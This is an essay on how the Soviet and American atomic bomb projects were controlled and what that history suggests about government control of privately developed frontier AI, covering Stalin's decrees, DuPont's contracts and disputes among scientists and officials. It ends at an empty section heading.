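# State-run atomic bomb projects and privately held AI capability: what the comparison shows about control

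## What does it mean to control a strategic technology?

The Manhattan Project built the first nuclear weapons for the United States during the Second World War, and the Soviet atomic project built the Soviet Union's first just after it. Both were state programs with the government as the only customer. By contrast, companies in the United States and China developed frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time, for a commercial market. Both governments now regard it as a matter of national security. People who argue about who should control AI often cite the bomb projects as a precedent, but they can mean several different things by "control".

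### The two bomb projects

The US Army took charge of the American effort in 1942 through a new organization, the Manhattan Engineer District. On July 16, 1945, its scientists exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert in a test named Trinity. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion and the peak workforce at about 130,000 people. The Army ran the nuclear program until January 1, 1947, when a civilian board, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over.

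The Soviet project began in February 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov and had only some twenty physicists and a small staff during the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Atomic Program* (2014). After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Stalin ordered a crash program, and a new agency, the First Main Directorate, ran it from August 1945. Kurchatov's group achieved its first chain reaction on December 25, 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb at Semipalatinsk on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after the Trinity test.

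### Fissile material and its nearest equivalents in AI

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons that split further atoms. Material that can sustain this reaction is called fissile, and a bomb uses either uranium-235 or plutonium. Scientists in several countries understood the principle by the early 1940s, but nobody had more than traces of the material.

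Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the reaction. The two are chemically identical, so no chemical process will separate them, and their masses differ by only a little over one percent. One method was to send a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more. Gosling reports that a single machine built with the laboratory equipment of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. In November 1941, an American scientific committee estimated that a bomb would take between two and 100 kilograms. The Army overcame the difficulty by building on an enormous scale. By the end of the war, its reservation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which housed the separation plants, was using one-seventh of the electric power produced in the United States.

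Bomb projects could avoid separating isotopes (forms of one element that differ only in weight) by making plutonium. Inside a nuclear reactor, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns by stages into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. For this, the projects needed a reactor, which was then a new kind of machine, and a chemical plant that workers had to run by remote control because of the radiation.

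Designing the bomb was a smaller obstacle than producing the material for it, at least for the uranium bomb. The designers at Los Alamos trusted that weapon enough that the Army dropped it on Hiroshima untested. The plutonium bomb was harder to design, but the Soviet project had help from spies, and its first bomb resembled the American one in structure, as the Presidential Library, a Russian state institution, acknowledges in *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. The Soviets still had to produce the plutonium themselves, and their first production reactor began to work satisfactorily only in the autumn of 1948, less than a year before the test. Espionage saved them six months to two years, by the museum's account. A government that controlled the plants therefore largely controlled the bomb.

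No single ingredient plays that part in AI. An article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, lists data, computing power, talent and energy as the things a country would need to control itself. Computing power, model weights and skilled staff matter most for control.

Compute means the specialized chips that train and run AI models, and the data centers that hold them. During training, the chips adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output fits its training examples. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training or needing help from the company that paid for it.

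Compute is thus roughly the counterpart of the plants at Oak Ridge, and weights are roughly the counterpart of what the plants produced, but the match is poor in two places. First, a kilogram of plutonium sits in one vault and a bomb uses it up, whereas a file of weights can sit in many data centers at once, and if someone copies it, the owner still has the file and may not notice. Second, Oak Ridge made one product for one buyer, whereas chips of the kind that train frontier models have many ordinary uses. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, reports that Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, rejected the comparison with atomic bombs on these grounds, citing video games, logistics and medical imaging. Huang is right about the uses, though he has an obvious commercial interest in the argument.

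Atomic bomb projects and AI development have both depended on scarce skilled staff. The chemical company DuPont, which took on the plutonium plants, could not have operated the pilot plant at Oak Ridge without the University of Chicago's scientists. The same dependence limits what a government could gain by taking over an AI company, because a state can acquire chips and weights by decree but engineers can resign. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized Chinese laboratory might lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state compute. That is a prediction, since no government has tried it with a leading laboratory.

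### Ownership, custody, direction and the authority to stop

Control over a strategic technology has four parts. Ownership is legal title, with the right to sell the asset and keep what it earns. Custody is physical possession, such as holding plutonium in a vault or model weights on servers. Direction is the power to decide what work is done, including what to build, for whom and for what uses. Authority to stop is the power to halt the work or withdraw the product, and to enforce that decision. It can exist without direction. A safety inspector, for example, can close a factory but has no say in what it makes.

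Different parties often hold these parts of control. At Oak Ridge, the government bought the land and paid for and owned Y-12, the plant that separated uranium isotopes with magnetic fields. A company, Tennessee Eastman, operated the plant, and its employees handled the uranium day to day inside a guarded military reservation. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the whole project, set the deadlines and approved design changes. He could also stop work. When the magnets in the plant's first section kept failing, Groves arrived on December 15, 1943, and shut that section down.

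Control of a commercial AI model is divided more widely. The laboratory that trains a model normally owns it, but many laboratories rely on cloud providers to host what they sell, so the weights run on another company's machines. In mid-2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic, officials believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards, but the problem was too limited to justify the restriction. Press reports said the warning had come from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Because the details remain secret or disputed, the episode is weak evidence about whether the restriction was justified, but better evidence about who had the authority to impose it. The Cairo Review concludes that companies and officials improvised the decision between them, and that nobody had settled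 who was entitled to make it.

Control was divided over both Y-12 and Fable 5. At Y-12 the US Army and a contractor shared it, and everyone there knew who could give which order, whereas no rule set out how control of Fable 5 was divided.

Control can also be split within a government. In 1946 Congress debated whether the Army or a civilian commission should hold the American atomic weapons, which the state would own either way. Groves opposed civilian custody, and his side lost.

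### State monopoly, nationalization and military-civil fusion

A state has a monopoly on a technology when only the state may own or direct it, whether by law or in practice. The American bomb effort was first a monopoly in practice, under wartime secrecy. U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) then wrote it into law, providing for government control of the "production, ownership, and use" of fissile material. Such a monopoly can later loosen without disappearing. The U.S. Code (2010), which reflects a later statute, still names the Commission as exclusive owner of the plants that produce nuclear material, but it exempts small research facilities, licensed plants, and those of a separate enrichment corporation. Historians also use "atomic monopoly" for the years 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with the bomb. That term describes a monopoly among countries,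 not who holds power inside one.

Nationalization is the taking of a company into state ownership. Writers use "soft nationalization" in at least two ways. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* applies "soft" to government equity stakes and to partnerships that share the wealth from AI, as opposed to "hard" outright ownership. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay about how the US government may come to control AI laboratories, uses the phrase more broadly for control that grows step by step through many separate policy measures. It outlines thirteen groups of these, including monitoring laboratories, limiting large-scale research, restricting customers and buying shares. The broader meaning, growing state control over a company that stays in private hands, is more useful for questions of control, since a government can buy shares and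 leave every decision to the managers.

A reader of the essay objected that a government sufficiently afraid of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would find a way past the legal and economic obstacles and take over the companies, or do something indistinguishable from it. A co-author replied that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that Washington probably wants only certain kinds of control, over weapons development, cybersecurity and Chinese access, which it can get while leaving civilian products largely alone. They disagree about how much control a frightened government would want. Both could accept that if a state already had custody, direction and the authority to stop, legal title would add little beyond the profits and the right to sell.

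Military-civil fusion is a Chinese policy of linking civilian and military work, which does not necessarily involve a change of ownership. *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* (Lee 2025) describes it as an effort to modernize the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, by joining civilian industry, universities and defense programs in developing technology with both civilian and military uses. Each generation of Communist Party leaders promoted some version of the idea, according to Air University's *Military-Civil Fusion Lexicon*, and Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy. Under Xi, "fusion" replaced an earlier official term, "integration", according to CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*.

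American officials have sometimes given the phrase a narrower and more hostile meaning. A US executive order of May 2020 defined military-civil fusion as action to acquire and divert foreign technology, a definition that CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, criticized as largely detached from the Chinese policy. A Chinese AI company that takes part is helping to divert foreign technology under the American definition, but under Lee's it may only be selling a civilian product that the army also finds useful. How much say the state has over that company is a separate question.

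### When the capability starts in companies

The state started the bomb projects, paid for the plants and was the only buyer of what they made. Tennessee Eastman, for example, had no other customer for uranium-235. Frontier AI companies already had weights, staff, investors and paying customers before either government sought a decisive say over them, and they can object when a government wants something else. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over two uses the company would not allow, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. They disagreed about who should direct the technology's use, not about who should own the company.

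When companies, rather than a state agency, develop a strategic capability, the government has to obtain each part of control from someone who already has it, through purchase, contract, law or pressure, and it may obtain some parts without the others. It might be able to stop one company but have no power over its rivals or over copies of the model weights abroad. Private ownership also puts more people in a position to refuse, but that makes a dangerous project easier to stop only if some of them can halt the work, rather than just decline to take part while others continue.

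## How did the Soviet state build a bomb industry by command?

The Soviet state owned every laboratory and factory it would need for a bomb, but for two and a half years ownership was not enough to build a bomb industry. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), Laboratory No. 2 of the Academy of Sciences, which Igor Kurchatov had led since 1943, had only 100 people in 1944, including support staff. In September 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Lavrentiy Beria, the chief of the secret police and a deputy head of the government, that the situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". He complained that many of the organizations that were supposed to help him made no progress because they underrated the problem and had no common leadership. The state had the authority to direct all of them, but nobody was using it to make them put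 uranium first.

### The decree of August 20, 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin gave the bomb project the command it had lacked. On August 20, 1945, as chairman of the State Defense Committee, the small cabinet that had run the war, he signed decree No. 9887ss/op. The letters stand for "top secret, special file", the highest Soviet classification. The number and date are well documented. A Russian military-history journal printed the text in 1995, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) is an English translation of it, and Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, quotes the decree from a later Russian edition of the original papers. Accounts differ on when Beria took over. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lavrentiy P. Beria* dates his appointment by Stalin to August 7, while Kovalchuk and colleagues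 point to a December 1944 resolution that made him responsible for overseeing uranium work. Whatever authority he held earlier, Beria ran the crash program through the bodies the decree created.

A Special Committee of nine men, chaired by Beria, supervised everything from prospecting for uranium to producing a bomb. Most members had authority over some part of the state. Georgy Malenkov ran the Communist Party's apparatus. Nikolai Voznesensky headed Gosplan, the agency that drew up the national economic plan. Boris Vannikov had run munitions production during the war, and Mikhail Pervukhin was a deputy head of government. Avraamy Zavenyagin was deputy head of the internal affairs commissariat, which ran the prison camps. Only Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa were scientists.

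Stalin set up the First Main Directorate, under the Special Committee, to supervise the research institutes, design offices and factories directly. He put Vannikov in charge of it and relieved him of the munitions post. Vannikov also headed a Technical Council of eleven members, eight of them scientists, which examined scientific plans and plant designs before they went to the Special Committee.

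These appointments came with powers that were unusual even for the Soviet Union. The Special Committee could issue orders that other government agencies had to carry out, and when it needed a decision of the whole government it went straight to Stalin. It set the Directorate's budget, workforce and materials, and Gosplan had to enter them in the plan under a separate heading, "special expenditures". The same heading covered work that other ministries did for the Directorate, so they had one less excuse for delay. Unlike other bodies, the Directorate and its plants did not have to register their staff with the financial authorities. No organization or person could interfere in the Directorate's work or ask for information about it without special permission from the State Defense Committee, and all its records went only to the Special Committee.

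The state already owned everything involved in the bomb project in August 1945, so Stalin reassigned only the other parts of control. He exempted the project from the budgets, staffing rules and demands for reports that Soviet agencies normally used to check one another. Below the State Defense Committee, which he chaired, nobody outside the project kept any authority to stop it.

Control of existing facilities also changed hands quickly. The Special Committee had ten days to propose which institutes and enterprises the Directorate should take over. The munitions commissariat gave up Plant No. 12 at Elektrostal, near Moscow, which would make uranium metal, along with a machine-building plant and a Leningrad design institute. The interior commissariat gave up its uranium mines in Central Asia and the research institute that served them. In late September the Special Committee brought in 20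 more institutions and gave them specific jobs. The Radium Institute in Leningrad, for example, had to study the chemistry of plutonium and find an industrial way to extract it.

The State Defense Committee dissolved soon after the war, and the Special Committee came under the ordinary government, which was renamed the Council of Ministers in March 1946. The arrangement otherwise lasted until June 1953, when Stalin's successors arrested Beria and immediately abolished the Special Committee.

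### How an order travelled

Most orders began as plans by scientists and managers, which the Technical Council examined. The Special Committee then discussed and corrected the draft and either issued an order itself or sent a decree to Stalin for approval. The final text assigned tasks to ministries, laboratories and builders, usually naming a responsible person and a date. The Directorate supplied materials and ran its own plants, while ministers were responsible for the work assigned to their factories. Progress reports went to the Special Committee.

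Participants and their successors disagree about who was really in charge of the bomb project. Kovalchuk and colleagues quote the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who concluded from the Special Committee's minutes that Kurchatov stated what he needed and Beria turned it into state orders. They work at the institute named after Kurchatov and wrote for an anniversary, so they could be expected to give the scientists some credit. Shamberg, an economist who had worked in the Soviet system and knew several of the leading figures, writes that senior officials repeatedly showed that they did not fully trust the physicists' advice. Both accounts could be true if officials accepted most technical proposals but kept the power to refuse them.

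Published decrees establish what Beria had the authority to order, but the evidence for how he used fear is mostly recollection. Shamberg writes that everyone on the project knew Beria could send them from a laboratory or building site to a prison camp. The bomb's chief designer, Yuli Khariton, wrote with a colleague after the Soviet collapse that Beria personified evil but was a first-class manager. Khariton had no evident reason to flatter Beria, whom the Soviet leadership had executed in 1953, though he may have wanted to show the project in a good light.

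### Design Bureau No. 11

Two published decrees from 1946 show how the Soviet state created a weapons laboratory by command. The laboratory, Design Bureau No. 11, was the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos and grew up around the village of Sarov, east of Moscow.

The Council of Ministers created Design Bureau No. 11 on April 9, 1946, in an order translated in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, Establishing Design Bureau No. 11* (1946). The ministers turned a section of Kurchatov's laboratory into the new bureau and placed it at a factory, Plant No. 550. Khariton became chief designer, and Pavel Zernov, a deputy minister of transport machine building, left his ministry to become the bureau's chief. The ministers also told the Institute of Chemical Physics, part of the Academy of Sciences, to transfer "all main forces" to calculations and tests for the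 bomb. The institute's director, Nikolai Semenov, had proposed measures to support this work, and a group of officials and scientists had five days to turn them into a draft decision.

The detailed orders followed on June 21 in *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), available in English from the Wilson Center Digital Archive. The officials who drafted them called the bomb a "jet engine" and its fissile material "fuel". Design Bureau No. 11 had to produce two versions, S-1, modeled on the American plutonium bomb, and S-2, modeled on the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Khariton and Zernov had ten days to finish the technical specifications and until September 1947 to build five prototypes of each version without the nuclear material. The plutonium version was due for a ground test by January 1, 1948, and the uranium version by June 1. Versions that an aircraft could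 drop were due in March 1948 and January 1949.

Other organizations received parts of the job. The resolution named a leader for each part, as these examples show.

| Task, in the coded language of the resolution | Organization | Leader | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Synchronous spark plug" | Research Institute No. 6, Ministry of Agricultural Machine Building | Zakoshchikov | October 1, 1946 |
| Casing | Design Bureau No. 47, same ministry | Kulakov | October 1, 1946 |
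| Automatic height controller | Research Institute No. 504, same ministry | Rassushin | January 1, 1947 |
| "Gun" for the uranium version | Design bureau of Plant No. 38, Ministry of Armaments | Kostin | January 1, 1947 |
| Power supply system | Laboratory No. 2 | Kurchatov | March 1, 1947 |

The ministers concerned, along with Kurchatov, Zernov and Khariton, had to report to the Special Committee every month. Beria therefore received reports from both the people who needed the parts and the people making them.

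Despite its name, the Ministry of Agricultural Machine Building had inherited wartime munitions plants, and Vannikov had become its minister in March. He also headed the First Main Directorate, so he was in charge of both bodies when the June resolution moved Plant No. 550 from the ministry to the Directorate. Disputes between departments were the usual cause of delay in a planned economy, but one could hardly arise here.

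The Interior Ministry did the construction. It could occupy up to 100 square kilometers of a nature reserve, and the head of the Russian republic's government had ten days to settle the boundary. The ministry was to finish the first group of buildings by October 1, 1946, without an approved design or cost estimate, and bill the government for its actual costs. The bureau submitted its accounts only to Vannikov personally, and he approved both its estimates and its spending.

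One annex is remarkably detailed for a document that Stalin signed. The automobile ministry had to deliver 25 vehicles within the month, and the textile ministry 1,000 meters of silk. The foreign trade minister was to look for one precision drilling machine, whatever its original purpose. While working at the site, staff received raises of 75 to 100 percent, three meals a day, and a promise that their families' homes elsewhere would stay reserved for them. The state ordered what a company would have bought for itself, and the order needed the head of government's signature.

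### Labor, uranium and money

*Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records a one-hour meeting on January 25, 1946, at which Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. Stalin also said that the state could let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. The notes are one man's record, but Kurchatov wrote them privately and at the time, and they agree with the pay and provisions that the government granted at Sarov five months later.

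The plutonium works in the Urals, Combine No. 817, employed about 45,000 construction workers in 1947 and 1948. Shamberg, who takes his labor figures from histories by Russian nuclear officials and veterans, reports that some were soldiers and civilians but most were prisoners. Another 7,000 prisoners worked on Plant No. 813, also in the Urals, which was to enrich uranium by forcing it as a gas through very fine filters. About 150 men slept in each wooden barracks there, and in the first years they did almost all the work by hand. Prisoners who exceeded the daily quota by 151 percent could have the day count as three days of their sentence.

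The state built closed settlements beside the plants for the people who would run them. The settlement at Combine No. 817 was code-named Chelyabinsk-40. Secrecy extended to ordinary language. Staff at Laboratory No. 2, for instance, said "silicon" when they meant uranium.

Uranium was the hardest material to find. In April 1945 the Central Asian mines had 565 workers, and donkeys and occasionally camels carried ore down from the Pamir Mountains. By the start of 1950, the enterprise that ran the mines, Combine No. 6, employed more than 18,000 people. It produced 66 tons of uranium in 1947 and 200 tons in 1949, when it dug roughly 2,000 tons of ore for each ton of uranium. The Soviet Union also developed mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland through agreements with their governments. These mines supplied about 209 tons in 1947 and 979 tons in 1949, the year of the first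 test, when they produced nearly five times as much as Combine No. 6. Without its power over Eastern Europe, the Soviet state would have achieved much less by commanding industry at home.

These labor figures describe single sites at different dates, so their sum is not a national workforce comparable to the Manhattan Project figure. Artemov and Vodichev (2023), in the book review *Staffing and Recruiting in the USSR Nuclear Project*, wrote that the project's staffing had not yet received adequate coverage. Cost is harder still to establish. The June 1946 resolution allotted 30 million rubles for the first buildings at Design Bureau No. 11 and a 25-million-ruble advance for its early expenses, but those sums cover only the start of one site. Even a complete total in rubles would understate what the project consumed, because prisoners cost it far less than hired workers would have.

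Artemov (2020), in *Nuclear Project in the National Economic Planning System*, concludes that the project's priority had a disorganizing effect on the economy, but that there was no other way to supply the project. The decrees support his first claim, since an order that moved most of a research institute to the bomb also took it away from its previous work. The second claim is harder to assess. The Soviet system had no other way to supply a crash program, but the urgency was Stalin's choice, and a slower program would have disrupted the economy less.

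### From the first reactor to the test

Kurchatov achieved his first chain reaction in December 1946 in F-1, a research reactor in Moscow. The reactor held about 45 tons of uranium and 400 tons of graphite, which slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms. Soviet mines could not yet supply that much uranium, so the project made up the shortfall from about 100 tons of uranium compounds that a Soviet team had found in Germany in 1945.

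Planners had designers working on the production reactor by March 1946, before F-1 had proved that a chain reaction would work, and construction began that year. The reactor reached its full design power on June 22, 1948, but it kept breaking down, and its operators had to shut it for major repairs from January to late March 1949. Meanwhile, a chemical plant next door began to separate plutonium. Each ton of uranium yielded only about 100 grams of plutonium and required more than 11 tons of nitric acid. Workers made the first small piece of metal, 8.7 grams, in April 1949 and the bomb's plutonium hemispheres by early August. The test followed on August 29.

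Khariton's bureau tested its plutonium bomb nearly twenty months after the January 1948 deadline. It could hardly have met that date, because the only reactor capable of making enough plutonium did not reach full power until almost six months after it. Stalin could assign people and equipment at once, but a reactor still needed time to turn uranium into plutonium. The state saved time chiefly by starting each stage before the previous one had succeeded and accepting the waste if the earlier one failed.

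Shamberg's claim that the fuel industry and the weapon had to start from scratch is fair for the plants but less so for the knowledge behind them. By 1937 Soviet physicists had built what he calls Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, and in 1940 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich worked out the conditions for a chain reaction. The Directorate could also draw on ministries that had just supplied the war effort. By the end of 1948, about 300 German specialists and skilled workers were in the Soviet Union, mostly to help enrich and purify uranium, although Soviet officials kept them away from weapon design. Spies supplied so much information about American work that Kurchatov analyzed 237 reports from the United States in one July 1943 memorandum. The Smyth Report, an official American history published in 1945, helped persuade Soviet specialists to rely on gas diffusion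 to enrich uranium.

### Kapitsa's dispute with Beria

Pyotr Kapitsa had more standing to object than almost any other Soviet scientist. He had worked with Ernest Rutherford at Cambridge until 1934, when the Soviet authorities refused to let him return to England after a visit home. The state built him an institute in Moscow, and during the war he ran a government department for producing oxygen with machines he had designed. He sat on the Special Committee and the Technical Council, and he was used to writing to Stalin directly.

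On October 3, 1945, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria treated scientists with too little respect, and asked to leave the project. Stalin did not reply, and Kapitsa wrote again on November 25. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov, 1991) quotes both letters at length from Kapitsa's own files. Kapitsa compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but cannot read the score. He wanted the project to concentrate on one line of work under one leader, whereas Kurchatov was pursuing several kinds of reactor and several methods of enrichment at once. Kapitsa also proposed that administrators' orders should require a scientist's signature, which would have given scientists a veto and so a share in the authority to stop work.

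Stalin released Kapitsa from both bodies in December 1945, and the project went on as before. Kapitsa kept his oxygen department for some months, and Stalin sent him a friendly note in April 1946, but by then Beria was responsible for the department. That month a commission approved Kapitsa's newest machine with minor reservations. In May the government ordered a review of the whole department and added three engineers to the commission whom Kapitsa considered his opponents. In June the enlarged commission judged German machines more economical. Kapitsa protested that it had not invited him to its meetings. On August 17 he lost the directorship of his institute and was put under house arrest, according to Nuremberg.Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021), which credits Stalin with the mild conditions. Kapitsa's son told PBS, the American public broadcaster, that his father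 spent seven years in the countryside, doing research in a makeshift laboratory.

Kapitsa's letters do not support his reputation in the West, recounted in The New York Review of Books, for having refused to work on the bomb. In the passages that Kozhevnikov quotes, Kapitsa complains about the management and suggests ways to produce the bomb faster and more cheaply. Kozhevnikov concludes that Kapitsa probably wanted more power over the project and threatened to resign to get it. Kapitsa's son recalled that his father and Beria "were rivals", which fits this reading. Kozhevnikov found no document showing that Beria arranged Kapitsa's removal in December 1945, but he thinks the circumstances make it likely.

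Kapitsa criticized Beria in letters to Stalin and stayed out of the prison camps, which Shamberg regards as rare luck. He could also leave the project, once Stalin allowed it. But he had no independent employer to go to and no way to publish his objections, and his letter of November 1945 did not become widely known until 1989. His departure did not deprive the project of anything only he could provide, and Kurchatov's first reactor worked four months after Kapitsa lost his institute.

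Scientists who accepted the chain of command had more room to disagree. Abram Alikhanov, who sat with Kapitsa on the Technical Council, argued for reactors that used heavy water instead of graphite. Kurchatov insisted on graphite and won. In December 1945, the month Kapitsa left the project, the government gave Alikhanov his own laboratory to develop heavy-water reactors.

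## How much of the Manhattan Project did private companies run?

Companies and universities did most of the work of the Manhattan Project, but the government paid for it, owned the main plants and took everything they produced. General Groves had to persuade companies to take the job, and the ones he most wanted could set conditions, whereas Stalin could move a uranium plant from one ministry to another by decree.

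Groves had some legal means of compelling companies, since a 1940 law let the president place compulsory orders with manufacturers and seize the plants of any that refused. That power worked best for goods manufacturers already knew how to make, such as shells or trucks. Nobody had yet built a reactor that could produce plutonium in quantity, and seizing a chemical company's plants would not have made its engineers design one.

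### What a contractor agreed to

Groves used an arrangement that American officials call "government-owned, contractor-operated", in which the state owns a plant and pays a company or university to run it. The idea dates back at least to the First World War, when the government had the chemical company DuPont build and run five explosives works, according to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*. One of them, near Nashville, came with a town for 30,000 workers.

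Companies usually began work before they had settled the terms with the government. Groves sent DuPont a letter contract on December 1, 1942, but they did not sign the final contract until November 6, 1943, the week DuPont's pilot reactor at Oak Ridge first ran. The First War Powers Act, passed after the attack on Pearl Harbor, allowed the War Department to set aside the ordinary rules on government contracts.

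The government then reimbursed the contractor's costs and paid a fee fixed in advance. Congress had banned fees set as a percentage of cost because they reward contractors for spending more. At Y-12, the magnetic separation plant, Tennessee Eastman received $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven "racetracks" (oval rings of magnets) and $4,000 for each one after that. The company had little risk of losing money and earned nothing extra by cutting costs, so the Army had to check spending itself.

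According to the Manhattan District's internal personnel history, which runs to the end of 1946, contractors could keep their usual pay scales if a War Department agency approved them. Any salary above $9,000 a year also needed the consent of Groves and the Under Secretary of War. Scientists had the strongest bargaining position. In many cases the District thought their demands unjustified but paid anyway, because the project could not succeed without the scientists.

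The government also carried the risk of accidents. In its letter to DuPont, the War Department recognized that "you have no experience or special knowledge in the field of this project", and promised to cover any loss, injury or lawsuit arising from the work, so a reactor failure would not ruin the company. DuPont in turn gave up all patent rights from the project to the government, which meant it could not build a private business on what it learned at public expense.

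DuPont sent uranium to 14 commercial metal firms, which rolled, machined or otherwise processed it for the reactors in their own workshops, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985). A consultant prepared the review when the Department of Energy was deciding whether it could clean up the sites. The firms mostly did the work on weekends, when the shops were closed, and the government owned the uranium throughout, including the scrap. To maintain secrecy, DuPont placed orders before anyone could explain the dangers of the metal, and in some cases nobody ever did. The firms had custody of a dangerous material for a few days at a time without knowing enough to object.

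### Priority over other war work

In 1942 the District could not get steel or electricians with money alone, because every war program wanted them. Within days of taking charge, Groves persuaded Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, to let the District use the AAA rating. The Board rationed industrial materials, and AAA was the highest priority, so suppliers had to fill those orders first.

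The District received similar treatment for labor. It was the first organization to use a system in which the government's employment service sent applicants to one employer before offering them any other work, and it later held top priority under that system nationwide. When the District still could not find enough machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission forced other employers to release them, over the protests of firms that also had urgent war contracts.

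These powers let the project command other American employers roughly as Beria's committee commanded Soviet ministries. American workers had more freedom than the prisoners who built the Soviet plutonium works in the Urals. They could quit, and high turnover was one of the District's main problems. But a worker who left a project job while the employer still needed him could be refused the certificate he needed for a new one, which in theory kept him out of work for sixty days. The District also persuaded the labor relations board to suspend union elections on grounds of secrecy.

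### Why DuPont hesitated

DuPont had made 40 percent of the smokeless powder the Allies used in the First World War, and it designed, built and ran its own factories. Groves wanted a single company to do all three for plutonium. He brought DuPont in to help with a pilot plant within three weeks of taking over the project in September 1942, and on October 31 he asked it to take on full-scale production as well.

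DuPont's directors had good reasons to refuse. The work was far outside the company's experience and would take engineers it was already short of. Crawford Greenewalt, a chemical engineer who became the company's liaison with the physicists, later recalled that nobody could be sure a reactor would run at the necessary power, that chemists could separate the plutonium, or that plutonium would make a bomb. Walter Carpenter, the company's president, feared an accident that might devastate the surrounding area. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he compared the job to building a perpetual-motion machine.

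Carpenter also feared the consequences of success. After the First World War, critics had called DuPont a "merchant of death" and accused it of encouraging war for profit. Making another fortune from an even more terrible weapon would have revived the charge.

A DuPont team spent a week reviewing research at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the University of Chicago group developing the reactor. On November 10, DuPont executives told Groves that regular production might be possible in 1945, but only if every favorable assumption held, and that the odds were poor. Groves answered that President Roosevelt considered the project of the utmost importance. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014) says Carpenter agreed only after Roosevelt telephoned him, while in the Department of Energy's account Groves passed on the president's view. Greenewalt remembered the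 decision as a patriotic duty once the company had the president's assurance.

Groves issued his letter the day before the Chicago group achieved the first chain reaction, so the government and DuPont committed to a factory before anyone had proved that its reactor would work. DuPont took a fee of one dollar and promised to leave the atomic business after the war. Carpenter could not have cited cost or danger as a reason to refuse, since the government was covering both. He used his bargaining power to protect the company's reputation and secure control of the work.

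### DuPont's engineers and the Chicago physicists

DuPont insisted from the start on complete control of the plutonium plants, and Groves gladly agreed because it spared him from settling disputes between a university and a company. The Chicago physicists had expected to direct the engineers. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) uses Greenewalt's project diary to show why DuPont would not accept this arrangement.

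The physicists proposed a pilot reactor that would run for about a month, then stand idle for a week or two while the radioactivity fell. Operators watching through a periscope would then take it apart, using a remotely operated saw to cut away the copper jacket and a crane with suction cups to lift out the graphite blocks one by one. This alarmed the people who ran chemical plants and had to prevent explosions. They wanted a reactor that could run continuously while workers removed and replaced the uranium. The Chicago group already had plans for a third reactor, and a team under the physicist Eugene Wigner had a fourth design.

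Tension between the Chicago scientists and DuPont's engineers was high at first and later eased. The Department of Energy's history describes the Chicago laboratory's role as subordinate, while Johnston writes that the engineers gained equal standing. Either way, the scientists no longer had the final say on how to build the plants. Their ideas were still essential, and DuPont eventually chose the water cooling that Wigner's group favored.

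DuPont built the reactors and chemical plants at Hanford, an isolated site on the Columbia River in Washington State. It hired more than 50,000 workers for the job, slightly more than the number who later built the Soviet plutonium works. Construction of the first production reactor, B Reactor, began in October 1943.

Wigner's group calculated that B Reactor needed about 1,500 tubes of uranium. DuPont's engineers made room for 2,004 by adding tubes in the corners of the graphite block, although some of the physicists thought the extra tubes were a waste of time and material. The reactor started up in late September 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, and it shut down. The next day it recovered, then lost power again.

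The cause was xenon poisoning. Splitting uranium atoms produces iodine that decays into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs so many neutrons that it can stop the chain reaction. The xenon itself decays within hours, so the reactor restarted. To keep it running, the operators loaded uranium into the spare tubes, which supplied enough extra neutrons to outweigh those the xenon absorbed. The reactor reached full power early in 1945. Without the spare tubes, DuPont would have had to rebuild the reactor or start another, with the uranium and graphite already committed.

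DuPont's engineers added the 504 extra tubes as a margin because nobody knew how such a large reactor would behave. They did not predict the xenon, although John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, had worried that some product of the reaction might absorb neutrons, and he helped to identify the xenon. The contract mattered too, because the government paid all costs and the extra tubes cost DuPont nothing. A company building at a fixed price would have had a reason to leave them out. Admirers of DuPont often cite the episode as proof that industry saved the bomb project from its scientists, but the evidence supports a narrower claim.

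### DuPont's departure

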